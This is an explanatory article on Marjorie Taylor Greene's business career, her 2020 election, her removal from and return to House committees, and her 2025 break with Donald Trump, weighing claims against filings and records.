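# Marjorie Taylor Greene's career in business and in Congress

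## Business career and election to Congress in 2020

Marjorie Taylor Greene (born 1974) is an American businesswoman and politician who represented Georgia's 14th congressional district, in the state's northwest, in the US House of Representatives from January 3, 2021, to January 5, 2026. She entered the House as a Republican and a vocal supporter of President Donald Trump. A month later she lost her committee seats over statements she had made before her election. She received new committee assignments in 2023, broke publicly with Trump in 2025 and resigned a year into her third term.

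Voters in each of 435 districts choose one House member every two years. The parties first pick their candidates in primaries. In Georgia, any voter can take part in either party's primary, and if no candidate wins a majority, the top two compete in a runoff some weeks later. In a district that one party dominates, that party's primary or runoff usually decides who goes to Congress. Much of a member's work happens in committees, which examine bills and investigate the government. Each party proposes its own members for committees, and the full House normally approves them without dispute. The Republican Steering Committee, a panel of party leaders and regional representatives, selects the Republican names. A member without a committee assignment can still speak and vote on the House floor but has little role in shaping bills.

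### Taylor Commercial

Greene had never held office before 2021 and campaigned on her business record. Most of that record concerns Taylor Commercial, a construction and renovation contractor in Alpharetta, north of Atlanta. According to her own biography, reproduced in the archival database SNAC's *Greene, Marjorie Taylor, 1974-*, Greene and her husband Perry bought the company in 2002, and it has since done a quarter of a billion dollars of construction projects. In a July 2020 letter to her opponent's lawyer, which Greene posted on Twitter, her attorney wrote that she had held 51 percent of the company since buying it from her father, had led it as majority owner since 2002, and took an active part in its "operation and management". In a campaign video, Greene said she had spent two decades running the business with her husband.

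In April 2021 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution compared these claims with the company's state filings and two decades of archived web pages, and found little sign of her in either. Greene's father, Robert Taylor, had started the original firm, Taylor Construction, in 1969 and made it a leading vinyl siding contractor. Perry Greene joined in 1997 and helped prepare it for a sale in 1999. Taylor then continued in business through an offshoot, Taylor Commercial, as chief executive, with Perry Greene, his son-in-law, as president. The company's July 2006 registration lists Perry Greene as chief executive in Taylor's place, and also as chief financial officer and secretary. The filings list Marjorie Greene as chief financial officer from mid-2007 through 2010. The company dropped her from its list of officers in 2011, and her name did not reappear in its filings until May 2019, when an amendment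 made her secretary. Two weeks later she announced her run for Congress.

Such filings list a company's officers, not its shareholders, so the eight-year gap is not evidence about who owned Taylor Commercial. Perry Greene's biography on the company website said that he acquired full ownership in 2006, which cannot be true if his wife had held 51 percent since 2002. The biography was marketing copy, and he may have loosely described the couple's joint holding as his own. Or Taylor may have sold in stages, transferring his last shares when Perry Greene replaced him as chief executive. A share register or a contract of sale would settle the question. Greene did not directly address the newspaper's written questions about her role, and replied that they showed the newspaper did not intend to write anything positive about the company.

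The evidence for later years is firmer. House members must report their assets and outside income every year, and the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Financial Disclosure Report* (2023), which Greene signed and which covers 2022, lists a "51% Interest" in Taylor Commercial worth between $5 million and $25 million. According to a note on the form, some other assets were no longer listed because her marital status had changed. The Clerk's *Financial Disclosure Report* (2024), covering 2023, and *Financial Disclosure Report* (2025), covering 2024, list the same stake in the same value band. Her income from it rose from between $100,001 and $1 million in 2022 to between $1 million and $5 million in each of the next two years. Greene reported these figures herself, but she certified them as true, and the percentage matches her attorney's letter of 2020. The reports give good reason to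 believe that she was the majority owner by the time she ran, but they do not show when she bought the shares.

A majority owner need not help run a company, and the evidence that Greene did is mixed. Her roughly three years as chief financial officer and her $100,000 salary in 2019, half of her husband's, suggest that she had a role in management, but the company's leadership pages never listed her among the executives. Ken Blankenship, an executive at the Atlanta firm Prestwick Development, told the Journal-Constitution that he usually dealt with Perry Greene or another executive and would not have recognized Marjorie Greene if she had walked in front of him. Prestwick used Taylor Commercial as general contractor on several apartment renovations in 2012, so his account reflects only one client's experience in one year.

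Greene's own statements are stronger evidence. She told an interviewer that while she owned a gym, from 2013 until about the start of 2017, she was "out of the construction business" and her husband was mostly handling it. Those years fall in the middle of the eighteen during which, according to her attorney, she led the company. Her later disclosures show no position at Taylor Commercial and no salary from it, but they add little because she was by then in Congress, where House rules restrict outside earnings. Her claim to majority ownership by 2020 therefore holds up fairly well, but the claim that she had led the company continuously since 2002 does not.

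### The gym

In 2011, the year the company dropped her from its filings, Greene first went to a CrossFit gym. CrossFit is a branded program of high-intensity training with its own competitions. She spent long days at the gym and traveled to national events, and by 2012 she was coaching part-time. In August 2013 she and Travis Mayer, a nationally recognized CrossFit athlete, opened a gym called CrossFit Passion in Alpharetta. By early 2017 she had left the business, and its corporate filings no longer listed her as registered agent.

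Her biography presents the gym as a success that she "started, grew, and sold", and as proof that she knew how to build something from the ground up. She was more modest in a 2015 interview, which Politico first reported and the Journal-Constitution later quoted. She said that she and Mayer knew a lot about coaching but little about business when they opened, so she asked everyone she could, including her husband, her father and Mayer's father. Many people open gyms that way, but the remark is strange from someone who had recently spent about three years as chief financial officer of a construction company, and it raises the question of how much work that job involved.

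### Public money

Greene campaigned against government spending and said in a candidate questionnaire that government should work like a profitable, customer-focused business. Her critics pointed out that Taylor Commercial had earned a good deal of money from projects with public subsidies. The main subsidy was the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, which Congress created in 1986. States give the credits to developers who build or renovate rental housing and reserve some of the units for lower-income tenants. Developers often sell the credits to private investors to pay for construction. The program was worth $9.5 billion a year when the Journal-Constitution looked into it.

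A contractor can benefit from the credit without claiming it, because the credit helps pay for the contractor's work. Taylor Commercial sought this work. In a 2013 blog post, it told developers that $16 million in credits would be available in Georgia that year and offered its expertise in using them. A year earlier, it had publicized its renovation of Raleigh Gardens, a North Carolina apartment complex, where Perry Greene said the money came from tax credits, city bonds and the federal housing department. The family may have had a financial interest in the project beyond its contracting work. Around the time the project began, Perry Greene formed a company called Greene Raleigh Gardens, LLC. In her 2020 candidate disclosure, Marjorie Greene valued the company at $50,001 to $100,000, with annual income of $15,001 to $50,000.

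It is hard to say how much of the company's business depended on subsidies. Its portfolio mixed market-rate and affordable housing, and in later years it showcased more upscale projects. Greene tweeted in late 2019 that around 40 percent of its work was "in black impoverished communities", but that figure does not measure its tax-credit work, because a building in a poor neighborhood is not necessarily subsidized. A contractor can consistently take jobs under an existing program while wanting a smaller government, but Greene did not answer when the newspaper asked whether she supported the tax credit.

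In 2020 Taylor Commercial also received $182,300 from the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small businesses forgivable federal loans to help them keep their staff during the pandemic. The company expected to save 12 jobs with the money. About two months later Greene put $450,000 into her own campaign. Although the timing looked bad, it does not show that any of the loan reached the campaign, and she contributed more than twice the amount of the loan. Her opposition to the pandemic relief spending that Congress had approved was more awkward, and in a July debate her runoff opponent asked how it fitted with taking the loan. In 2021, as a member of Congress, she called a relief bill that put billions more into the program a "woke progressive Blue State Bailout".

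### From the 6th district to the 14th

Greene opened her campaign on June 4, 2019, in Georgia's 6th district, in the northern suburbs of Atlanta, where she lived. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Business owner enters 6th District GOP race with pledge to cut spending* (2019) described her as the owner of Taylor Commercial, who had bought out her father in 2002 and renovated buildings in 11 states. This was her own account of her career, and the newspaper examined the filings two years later. She promised to balance the federal budget, oppose the large year-end spending bills that Congress passes when it runs out of time, and replace federal income taxes with a national sales tax.

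Greene started in a difficult race. The Republican field already included Karen Handel, a widely known former member of Congress endorsed by party leaders in Washington, and Brandon Beach, a state senator. The nominee would face Lucy McBath, the Democrat who had unseated Handel in 2018. Greene criticized Handel's votes for large spending bills and called her a "professional campaigner" who kept losing.

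On December 13, 2019, Greene moved her campaign to the 14th district, a much safer seat. Tom Graves, the Republican who held it and had served in the House since 2010, had decided not to run again. The Constitution requires House members to live in their state but not in their district, so the move was legal. She bought a house in Paulding County, inside the 14th, and by the time she took office she reported living in Rome, the largest city in that part of the state.

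The move probably mattered more than anything else she did in the campaign. The Cook Political Report had ranked the 14th District as the tenth most Republican in the country, 27 points more Republican than the national average over the previous two presidential elections. In the 6th, Handel won the nomination but lost to McBath in November by about 36,000 votes. If Greene had stayed in the 6th, she would have had to beat Handel and then win over suburban voters who were moving toward the Democrats.

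Greene also helped her campaign by lending it $950,000 of the $2.63 million it took in, according to LegiList's *Campaign Finance*, a summary of federal filings. Individual donors gave about $1.6 million. Her strongest rival, the neurosurgeon John Cowan, took in a little under $1.5 million. Both candidates' totals run to the end of 2020. Greene kept raising money as the nominee long after Cowan was out of the race, so the totals overstate the gap between them while they were competing.

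### The primary and the runoff

Nine Republicans entered the primary of June 9, 2020. Greene ran on the slogan "Save America, Stop Socialism!" and presented herself as both a construction executive and a fighter. Shortly before the vote, Facebook took down a video in which she held a rifle and warned antifa, the loose left-wing protest movement, to stay out of northwest Georgia. Ballotpedia's *Georgia's 14th Congressional District election, 2020 (August 11 Republican primary runoff)* lists 43,892 votes for Greene, or 40.3 percent, and 22,862 for Cowan, or 21.0 percent. Greene fell short of a majority, so the two went to a runoff on August 11.

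Greene's past online activity then became the main story of the race. She had joined Twitter in January 2017 and begun writing for far-right websites, and some of her posts and videos supported QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump is secretly fighting a ring of Satan-worshipping child traffickers inside the government. This activity had raised her profile on the right before she ran. After the primary, Politico reported on videos in which she made derogatory comments about Muslims and Black people, and the race drew national attention. Doug Collins, a Georgia congressman, condemned the comments. Greene did not apologize. She said the "Fake News Media" would call every Republican and Christian conservative a racist, and that she was sorry her future colleagues could not stand up to the pressure.

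Cowan and Greene agreed on most issues, so he argued that she would be a liability. In one debate he told her that "the Democrats will use you as their chief fundraiser", and that he would be Trump's best ally by keeping her out of office. He also criticized her for switching districts. Greene called him a Republican in name only, and pointed out that he had given money to Chris Christie's presidential campaign in 2016 but never to Trump's.

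Good Morning America reported that some of Greene's backers supported her through the runoff, including the House Freedom Fund, which raises money for the most conservative group of House Republicans, and Representative Jim Jordan of Ohio, an ally of Trump. Greene won by 43,813 votes to 32,982, or 57.1 percent to 42.9. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger Certifies Election Results for August 11 Runoff* (2020) announced the certification of the results on August 26.

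Greene received 79 fewer votes in August than in June, but her share rose because the total fell by about 32,000. The other seven candidates had together won about 42,000 votes in June, and Cowan needed most of those voters to return and vote for him, but he gained only about 10,000 votes. The summer's controversy did not visibly reduce Greene's vote total, though she may have lost some voters and gained others.

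Charles Bullock, a political scientist at the University of Georgia, told the Journal-Constitution that Greene's mix of business experience and hard-line conservatism was "very well calibrated for that district". Her business record received little scrutiny during the campaign. Cowan raised the pandemic loan, and a dispute between their lawyers had produced the letter about her 51 percent, but the newspaper published its full review only after she had entered Congress.

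### Trump's praise

Trump, whose support later became very important to Greene's career, first praised her publicly on Friday, June 12, 2020, three days after the primary. The Jewish Journal (2020) reported that he shared a story from a pro-Trump website about her result and wrote "A big winner" and "Congratulations!" It also reported that Greene had refused to disavow a white supremacist with whom she had posed for a photograph.

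Trump made no endorsement in the runoff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). On August 12, the morning after Greene won it, Trump (2020) congratulated her on Twitter as a "future Republican Star" and "a real WINNER!" Greene replied that he had inspired her to run, according to PBS. Scanlan (2020), in *Trump praises QAnon-embracing candidate who won GOP runoff in Georgia*, fairly described the message as a tweet of support, though it does not contain the word "endorse."

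Trump first clearly backed Greene as the party's candidate on August 12, and any formal endorsement came later, so she won the nomination without the endorsement he would withdraw in 2025. His name surely helped her indirectly, since she ran as his admirer in a district that admired him, and his June tweet reached voters two months before the runoff.

### The general election and after

Forecasters rated the seat safe for the Republicans. The Democratic candidate, Kevin Van Ausdal, an IT specialist, dropped out on September 11, but his name stayed on the ballot, so Ballotpedia's *Georgia's 14th Congressional District election, 2020* describes him as having "unofficially" withdrawn. Greene won the election on November 3. The official count by the Clerk of the House of Representatives gives her 229,827 votes and Van Ausdal 77,798, or 74.7 percent to 25.3 percent, and Ballotpedia reports the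 same vote totals.

Greene had no active opponent in 2020, so her 74.7 percent of the vote is a poor guide to her personal popularity. She won again in 2022 with 65.9 percent against the Democrat Marcus Flowers, and in 2024 with 64.4 percent against the Democrat Shawn Harris, a retired general. Inside Elections' *Georgia 14th District* gives the 2024 count as 243,446 votes to 134,759.

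## Removal from House committees in 2021 and committee work after 2023

Republican leaders gave Greene seats on the Budget Committee and the Education and Labor Committee when she entered the House in January 2021. On February 4 the House voted 230 to 199 to remove her from both. She spent the rest of her first term without a committee assignment.

### House Resolution 72

Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the resolution that removed Greene from her committees, the House of Representatives' *H. Res. 72* (2021). It is barely a page long and rests on one ground, the House rule that members must behave "in a manner that shall reflect creditably on the House." It adds that Greene should lose her seats "in light of conduct she has exhibited" but does not describe the conduct, which Democrats detailed in the debate.

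The most serious statements concerned Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker. In January 2019 Greene "liked" a Facebook comment saying that a bullet to the head would be a quicker way to remove Pelosi. That year she also started a petition to impeach Pelosi for treason and stressed that the crime carries the death penalty. When someone online asked about hanging Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, Greene replied "Stage is being set," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bipartisan House majority votes to remove Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene*.

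She had also endorsed claims that gun-control supporters staged the school shootings at Sandy Hook in 2012 and Parkland in 2018. 12News reported that in November 2018 she spoke of a "so-called" plane hitting the Pentagon on September 11, 2001. She had said that Muslims "do not belong in our government," and had wondered online whether a space laser linked to the Rothschild banking family caused wildfires in California.

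Steny Hoyer, the Democratic majority leader, brought to the House floor a poster of an image that Greene had put on Facebook a few months earlier. The image, captioned "Squad's Worst Nightmare," showed her with a rifle beside the faces of Ilhan Omar, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Rashida Tlaib, members of a group of left-wing Democrats known as the Squad.

### The debate

The House debated the matter in two rounds, and almost no one defended what Greene had said. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the Democratic chair of the Rules Committee, opened the first round, recorded in the Congressional Record as *Providing for Consideration of H. Res. 72* (2021). He argued that serving on a committee "is not a right, it is a privilege," and that a member who encourages violence against colleagues should lose it. Parties had previously disciplined their own members. Democrats took a committee seat from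 William Jefferson in 2006 over a corruption case, and Republicans removed Steve King from his committees in 2019 over racist comments. McGovern said the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, had instead rewarded Greene with two seats.

Tom Cole of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, called Greene's comments "deeply offensive" but opposed the resolution. He said she had made them before she was a candidate, when the House's code of conduct did not apply to her. He also objected that Democrats had bypassed the Ethics Committee, which investigates members' conduct and has equal numbers from each party. His main objection was that no majority had ever vetoed the minority's committee assignments. He warned that the House would change hands one day and that Democrats risked "a tit-for-tat exchange of escalating partisan punishment."

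Cole was right about the history. Jacobson (2022), in *How a House speaker could kick some lawmakers off committees*, found that committee removals were rare before Greene's, and that in the recent cases the member's own party had made the decision. Cole was only partly right about the timing. Greene liked the comment about a bullet before she opened her first campaign in June 2019, but she posted the rifle image as a candidate.

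The arguments about the Ethics Committee were more evenly matched. McGovern replied that Jefferson and King had lost their seats without any ethics proceeding. That is true, but their own parties had decided to punish them, and an evenly divided committee is a more important safeguard when the majority wants to punish someone on the other side. Ted Deutch of Florida, the committee's Democratic chair, gave a better answer in the second round (Congressional Record, 2021). He said Republicans wanted the committee to take the case while also arguing that it had no power over statements from before an election. If they were right on both points, nobody could hold Greene accountable. This was a fair reply to several Republicans, but less so to Cole, who had suggested that the committee consider whether the code should cover earlier conduct.

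Cole proposed a House rule requiring the consent of a member's party leader before anyone could bring up a resolution to remove that member from a committee. Democrats blocked a vote on the proposal, 218 to 209. McCarthy told the House that Democrats had also turned down his offer to take Greene off Education and Labor, the assignment that most troubled them because of her claims about school shootings.

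Greene spoke for about ten minutes, wearing a mask with the words "FREE SPEECH." She said she had come across QAnon at the end of 2017 and stopped believing in it later in 2018, when she found lies in its posts. She said that school shootings were "absolutely real" and that the September 11 attacks "absolutely happened." She said she regretted what she called "words of the past" and had never repeated them in her campaign. She did not take back her remarks about Pelosi or Muslims, and she accused the news media of being "just as guilty as QAnon of presenting truth and lies."

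McGovern answered that some of the worst episodes came after the change of heart Greene had described. The treason accusation and the comment about a bullet dated from 2019. That year she had also followed David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland shooting, on the Capitol grounds and called him a coward. These examples show hostility to Pelosi and Hogg, not a continuing belief in QAnon. McGovern had better evidence of that belief in a local interview from July 2020, in which Greene said of QAnon, "I've only ever seen patriotic sentiment coming out of that source." It is hard to see how she could have said this if she had caught the same source lying two years before.

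Her conduct that week also made her regret less convincing. The night before the vote, she expressed regret to her Republican colleagues in a closed meeting, and many gave her a standing ovation. Cole, who was there, said they were applauding her regret, not her original statements. The same night, she tweeted about raising $175,000 from the dispute and wrote, "We will not back down."

Eleven Republicans joined 219 Democrats in the final vote to remove Greene from her committees. Axios' *House votes to remove Marjorie Taylor Greene from committee assignments* lists them as John Katko, Chris Jacobs and Nicole Malliotakis of New York; Mario Díaz-Balart, Carlos Gimenez and Maria Elvira Salazar of Florida; Adam Kinzinger of Illinois; Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania; Young Kim of California; Chris Smith of New Jersey; and Fred Upton of Michigan.

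Committee seats bring members influence over policy, attention and campaign money, according to Steven Smith, a political scientist whom Jacobson interviewed. Greene lost that influence, but she already had attention and money. In early 2023, Michigan Public's *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene is having a moment. What does it mean?* (2023) described her as one of the Republican Party's most prolific fundraisers.

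### Cole's warning

The House removed another Republican from his committees nine months later. Paul Gosar of Arizona had posted a manipulated video in which he appeared to kill Ocasio-Cortez and attack President Joe Biden. On November 17, 2021, the House censured him and took away his seats on the Natural Resources and Oversight committees. The vote was 223 to 207, with two Republicans in favor, according to E&E News' *House censures Gosar, removes him from committees*. The case against him was stronger than the one against Greene. The House's *H. Res. 789* (2021) describes the video in detail and notes that Gosar posted it on his official account while a sitting member. His removal shows how soon Democrats used their new power again. It was not retaliation, since they still held the majority.

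The next day, McCarthy said he would restore Greene and Gosar to committees, perhaps "better" ones, if Republicans won the House, and hinted at removing Democrats in retaliation, CNN's Zanona reported in *McCarthy says he'd put Greene and Gosar back on committees*. Pelosi said Democrats would not abandon their responsibilities for fear of what Republicans might do later.

Republicans won the House in 2022, and on February 2, 2023, nearly two years after Greene's removal, they removed Omar from the Foreign Affairs Committee by a vote of 218 to 211. The Congressional Record's *Removing a Certain Member from a Certain Standing Committee of the House* (2023) leaves little doubt that the two removals were connected. Michael Guest of Mississippi, the Republican chair of the Ethics Committee, said that his party was "following the roadmap" that Democrats had approved. Susan Wild of Pennsylvania,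 the committee's senior Democrat, called Omar's removal "payback." The resolution cited the same rule that had been used against Greene, which requires members to reflect creditably on the House.

The cases differed in some ways. Republicans listed six statements by Omar, most about Israel and all from her time in Congress, and removed her from only one committee. One statement was a 2019 tweet suggesting that money explained American politicians' support for Israel. Leaders of her own party had condemned the tweet as antisemitic. Hoyer argued that the House had removed Greene and Gosar for threatening colleagues, not for their speech. That argument fits Gosar's case well but Greene's less well, because the 2021 resolution removing her mentions no threat and Democrats spent much of that debate on her conspiracy theories and bigotry.

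Republicans had dropped their own complaint about procedure, and they brought the resolution to the floor before the Ethics Committee had held its first meeting of the new Congress. They included language about an appeal, but Wild pointed out that it was in the preamble and was not binding. Two Republicans, Victoria Spartz of Indiana and Nancy Mace of South Carolina, had at first opposed removing Omar, and Spartz said that "two wrongs don't make a right," according to CBS News, but both voted for the resolution. Greene also voted for it, as did all seven Republicans still in the House who had voted to remove her from her committees. Malliotakis told the chamber that she was being consistent.

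Cole voted for it too, so he and his colleagues helped fulfil a prediction he had made a week earlier. He had said, in Michigan Public's *Democrats are crying foul as House Republicans sort key committee assignments* (2023), that the precedent was "likely to happen in reverse" and that Democrats had brought this on themselves.

McCarthy also kept two California Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, off the Intelligence Committee, but this is weaker evidence for Cole's warning. The Speaker decides who sits on that committee, so McCarthy didn't need a House vote or the Greene precedent. His supporters instead cited Pelosi's refusal to seat several Republicans on the committee investigating the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol.

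### Return to committees in 2023

By then Greene was one of McCarthy's closest allies. McCarthy had avoided criticizing her by name in public, preferring private talks that she called visits to the principal's office. Axios' *How Kevin McCarthy won over Marjorie Taylor Greene* (2023), summarizing New York Times reporting, attributes part of her loyalty to hearing from a former colleague that McCarthy had yelled at Hoyer over her 2021 removal. In 2022 McCarthy's chief counsel spent hours trying to get Twitter to lift its ban on her personal account.

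Greene repaid McCarthy in January 2023, when about 20 hard-line Republicans refused to make him Speaker and forced the House through 15 ballots. She shared most of their views but backed him throughout and scolded the holdouts in front of reporters. On January 17 the Republican Steering Committee voted to put her on the Homeland Security and Oversight committees, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The full Republican conference still had to ratify the choices, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Green Welcomes New Members to Committee on Homeland Security* (2023). McCarthy then named her to the select subcommittee on the coronavirus pandemic, Government Executive (2023) reported.

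Greene probably would have returned to committees even without supporting McCarthy in the speakership fight, though perhaps not to ones as good. He had promised her committee seats more than a year before the fight, and he needed nearly every Republican vote. He also gave Oversight seats to Lauren Boebert and Scott Perry, who had both held out against him, Good Morning America (2023) reported. Still, Greene's support surely helped her. She had wanted a seat on Oversight, which was about to investigate Biden and which Washington Examiner's *Marjorie Taylor Greene scores spot on Homeland Security and House Oversight committees* called powerful.

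While on the Homeland Security Committee, Greene introduced a resolution to impeach Alejandro Mayorkas, the cabinet secretary responsible for the border. The House adopted it by a single vote in February 2024, and the Senate dismissed the charges in April.

Greene lost other allies over her alliance with McCarthy. In June 2023 the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives whose fundraising arm had backed her in 2020, voted to expel her after she supported McCarthy's debt-limit deal with Biden and insulted Boebert on the House floor. She got on much worse with Mike Johnson, who became Speaker that October after rebels ousted McCarthy. Johnson relied on Democratic votes to pass spending bills and aid to Ukraine, and on May 8, 2024, Greene forced a vote on removing him. The House voted 359 to 43 to set her motion aside, and only ten other Republicans sided with her.

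### The DOGE subcommittee

Despite the failed motion, Greene soon gained a leadership role. After Trump won the 2024 election, James Comer, the Republican chair of the Oversight Committee, chose her to lead a new Subcommittee on Delivering on Government Efficiency. The DOGE subcommittee shared its initials and aims with the Department of Government Efficiency, the executive branch's cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in early 2025, but it was a separate body. It could call witnesses and publicize what it regarded as waste, but it had no power to cancel contracts or cut budgets. Greene remained chair through 2025, even as she began to quarrel with the White House.

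Her best-known hearing, on March 26, 2025, dealt with public broadcasting. Greene summoned Katherine Maher, the chief executive of the radio network NPR, and Paula Kerger, the chief executive of the television network PBS. She accused both networks of left-wing bias and called for Congress to defund and dismantle the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public stations. Maher admitted that NPR had been wrong not to cover the Hunter Biden laptop story sooner and more aggressively. When Greene displayed a picture of a drag performer as an example of PBS's programming for children, Kerger replied that PBS had never broadcast the segment.

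Democrats defended public stations as a source of local news and emergency alerts, especially in rural areas. They also called the hearing a distraction and wanted instead to investigate that week's news that senior officials had discussed a military strike in Yemen in a group chat that included a journalist. Robert Garcia of California mocked the hearing by asking whether the Sesame Street puppet Elmo had ever been a member of the Communist Party.

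Greene got what she wanted within months. On May 1 Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to stop funding NPR and PBS, and in July Congress canceled the corporation's $1.1 billion for the next two years. On August 1 the corporation announced that it would wind down. The hearing gave Republicans material to support the cuts, but it is hard to credit Greene with the result, because many Republicans had wanted to end the funding for decades and the White House made the formal request.

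The June 24 hearing had a broader aim. Greene wanted Congress to make the DOGE cuts permanent by writing them into law. Musk's team had canceled contracts and grants by executive action, which a later president could reverse, and Congress had already approved much of the money. Democrats had argued all year that the team had usurped Congress's power over spending, gained access to sensitive personal data and damaged services people relied on, and they saw no reason to make its work permanent.

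The Department of Government Efficiency was then claiming about $180 billion in savings on its website. Politico examined the part of the total from canceled contracts, which the department put at $52.8 billion through July 2025. It matched $32.7 billion of this to contract records and estimated that those contracts had actually saved about $1.4 billion. The difference arose mainly because the department counted the maximum a contract could ever cost, while agencies often spend far less. Politico's review did not cover grants, leases or staff cuts, so it does not give a corrected total, but an error of that size in the contracts makes the $180 billion hard to believe.

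Greene had a point about permanence, because money saved on a canceled contract generally stays with the agency unless Congress takes it back. Congress took back very little, as the July law that ended the broadcasting funding canceled about $9 billion, or 5 percent of the savings the department claimed. Most of that was foreign aid. The House had first passed the bill on June 12, twelve days before Greene's hearing.

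## The break with Donald Trump in 2025

Greene began 2025 in good standing with Trump. She chaired a subcommittee, and no Republican had challenged her in the 2024 primary. On November 14 Trump withdrew his endorsement of her and offered to back an opponent. By then they had disagreed about wars abroad, health insurance and the Epstein files, and Trump had discouraged her from running for higher office.

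### The Senate race and the budget bill

In May Greene announced that she would not run for the Senate in 2026 against Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat, who had publicly questioned whether she had the "guts" to face him. A poll that month by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution put Ossoff 17 points ahead of her. *Trump finally breaks with MAGA stalwart Marjorie Taylor Greene* (Kinnard, 2025) reports that when she announced her decision, she attacked some Republican donors and consultants who feared she would lose. Trump later said he had sent her a poll of his own that gave her no chance.

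That same month Greene voted for Trump's main piece of legislation, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which combined tax cuts with money for border security. It also contained the AI moratorium, which would have stopped states from regulating artificial intelligence for ten years. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Ballotpedia's *House passes One Big Beautiful Bill Act budget reconciliation bill 215-214* (2025) lists five Republicans who did not vote for it, and Greene is not among them. On June 3 she wrote on X that she had not known about the provision and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," the Washington Examiner (2025) reported. Democrats mocked her for not reading the bill. In a floor speech the next day, she argued that states must keep the right to protect their people from a technology whose future nobody could predict (Congressional Record,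 2025). Caldwell's *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson replied that heavy regulation by Democratic states could weaken the country against China, and said that Trump supported the provision. Greene said she would vote against the final bill unless the Senate took the moratorium out. Her threat carried some weight because the House had passed the bill by only one vote, but she was far from alone in opposing the moratorium. On July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

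### Iran and Gaza

In June, Greene sat in Trump's box at a military parade on his birthday, their last public appearance together before they split in November. Also in June, Trump was considering whether to join Israel's attack on Iran. When the commentator Tucker Carlson opposed the idea, Trump called him "kooky," and Greene publicly sided with Carlson.

Trump then ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites. Greene told Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, on his show that the country was "turning back on the campaign promises" and had "bombed Iran on behalf of Israel," according to Michigan Public's *The Epstein files are just the latest fracture in Trump's MAGA coalition* (2025). She had already objected to foreign wars in her February 2021 floor speech defending her committee seats, and she had tried to remove Johnson in 2024 after he helped pass aid to Ukraine. Less than three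 weeks before the strikes, she had warned against a war with China in her speech on the AI moratorium.

Greene went further over Gaza. Trump was working closely with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Some Republicans were uneasy about humanitarian conditions in the territory, but Greene wrote on social media that Israel was committing genocide. Her opposition to paying for other countries' wars can explain why she wanted to stop aid to Israel, but not why she accused it of genocide. In 2023 she had voted to remove Ilhan Omar from the Foreign Affairs Committee over statements mostly about Israel.

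In July Greene also ruled out a run for governor. In her message, she blamed a "good ole boy" system in the state party for endangering Republican control of Georgia.

### The Epstein petition

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex-trafficking charges. Many of Trump's supporters had expected his administration to publish the government's records of the case, and they were angry when the Justice Department said in July 2025 that it would release no more of them. On July 15, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, introduced a measure to force their release.

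The majority party's leaders normally decide what the House votes on, and Johnson did not want to hold this vote. Members can force a vote with a discharge petition if 218 of them, a majority of the full House, sign it. Rep. Thomas Massie's office said he would circulate a petition if the House did not take up the proposal within seven legislative days.

Greene signed Thomas Massie's discharge petition on September 2, 2025. Massie filed it that day, according to the Congressional Record (2025), and Blaze Media's *White House slams Massie's Epstein bill as a 'very hostile act'* (2025) reports that she signed within two hours. The Washington Examiner's *Marjorie Taylor Greene and Eric Burlison join Thomas Massie discharge petition* (2025) said on July 16 that Greene and Burlison, of Missouri, had signed, but the petition had not yet been filed. In the post the article quotes, Greene wrote only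 that she was cosponsoring the measure and "will sign the discharge petition." Burlison's name is not on the petition. Some of the confusion comes from Democrats and Republicans who spoke of the petition and the July measure as one thing.

A White House official told NBC that the administration would view support for the petition as "a very hostile act" and argued that the House Oversight Committee was already getting a fuller release with the Justice Department's help. Officials also called Republicans to urge them not to sign. Greene, who sat on the Oversight Committee, said she had received "a lot of pushback" from the administration, according to Axios' *GOP support erodes for Epstein files petition* (2025).

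She kept her name on the petition and also proposed reading out the names of men whom Epstein's victims accused in the House chamber, where the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say. Massie credited her with the idea.

### The shutdown and health insurance

The federal government shut down on October 1 because Congress had not agreed on a spending bill. Democrats refused to support one unless Republicans extended tax credits that lowered the cost of insurance bought under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law (Obamacare). The credits were due to expire at the end of the year. Republican leaders wanted to reopen the government without a deal on the credits, and Johnson kept the House in recess.

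Greene said her party had no plan for people whose premiums were about to rise, and she claimed to have "yelled at Mike Johnson" about it on a conference call. She told the Journal-Constitution that the problem was "crippling Americans' abilities to make ends meet." But she did not adopt the Democrats' health policy. The Washington Examiner's *Marjorie Taylor Greene 'OK' with Trump rift* quotes her calling the crisis a "Democrat-made mess" and asking for an "off-ramp from Obamacare," with more competition and clearer prices. *Marjorie Taylor Greene's Trump Pivot Explained* (Klas, 2025) reports that she wanted Congress to end the shutdown by agreeing to extend the credits. The two accounts are compatible if Greene wanted to keep the credits for now and replace the law later. The shutdown ended on November 12, after 43 days, without an extension, though Senate Republicans promised to hold a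 vote on one in December.

During the shutdown Greene also attacked Trump's help for Argentina. His administration had authorized a $20 billion currency swap to steady the country's economy and planned to import more Argentine beef. Greene told Carlson that the money was "one of the grossest things" she had ever seen and that the beef plan was a "punch in the gut" to American ranchers. Other Republicans also objected to the beef plan.

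She was still careful about Trump himself, and until November she mostly blamed his staff or the party's leaders in Congress. In an October interview with Axios, she called his second-term agenda "America Last," a play on "America First," his promise to put the country's interests ahead of foreign commitments. But she insisted that she was also praising him and said she was tired of headlines that left this out.

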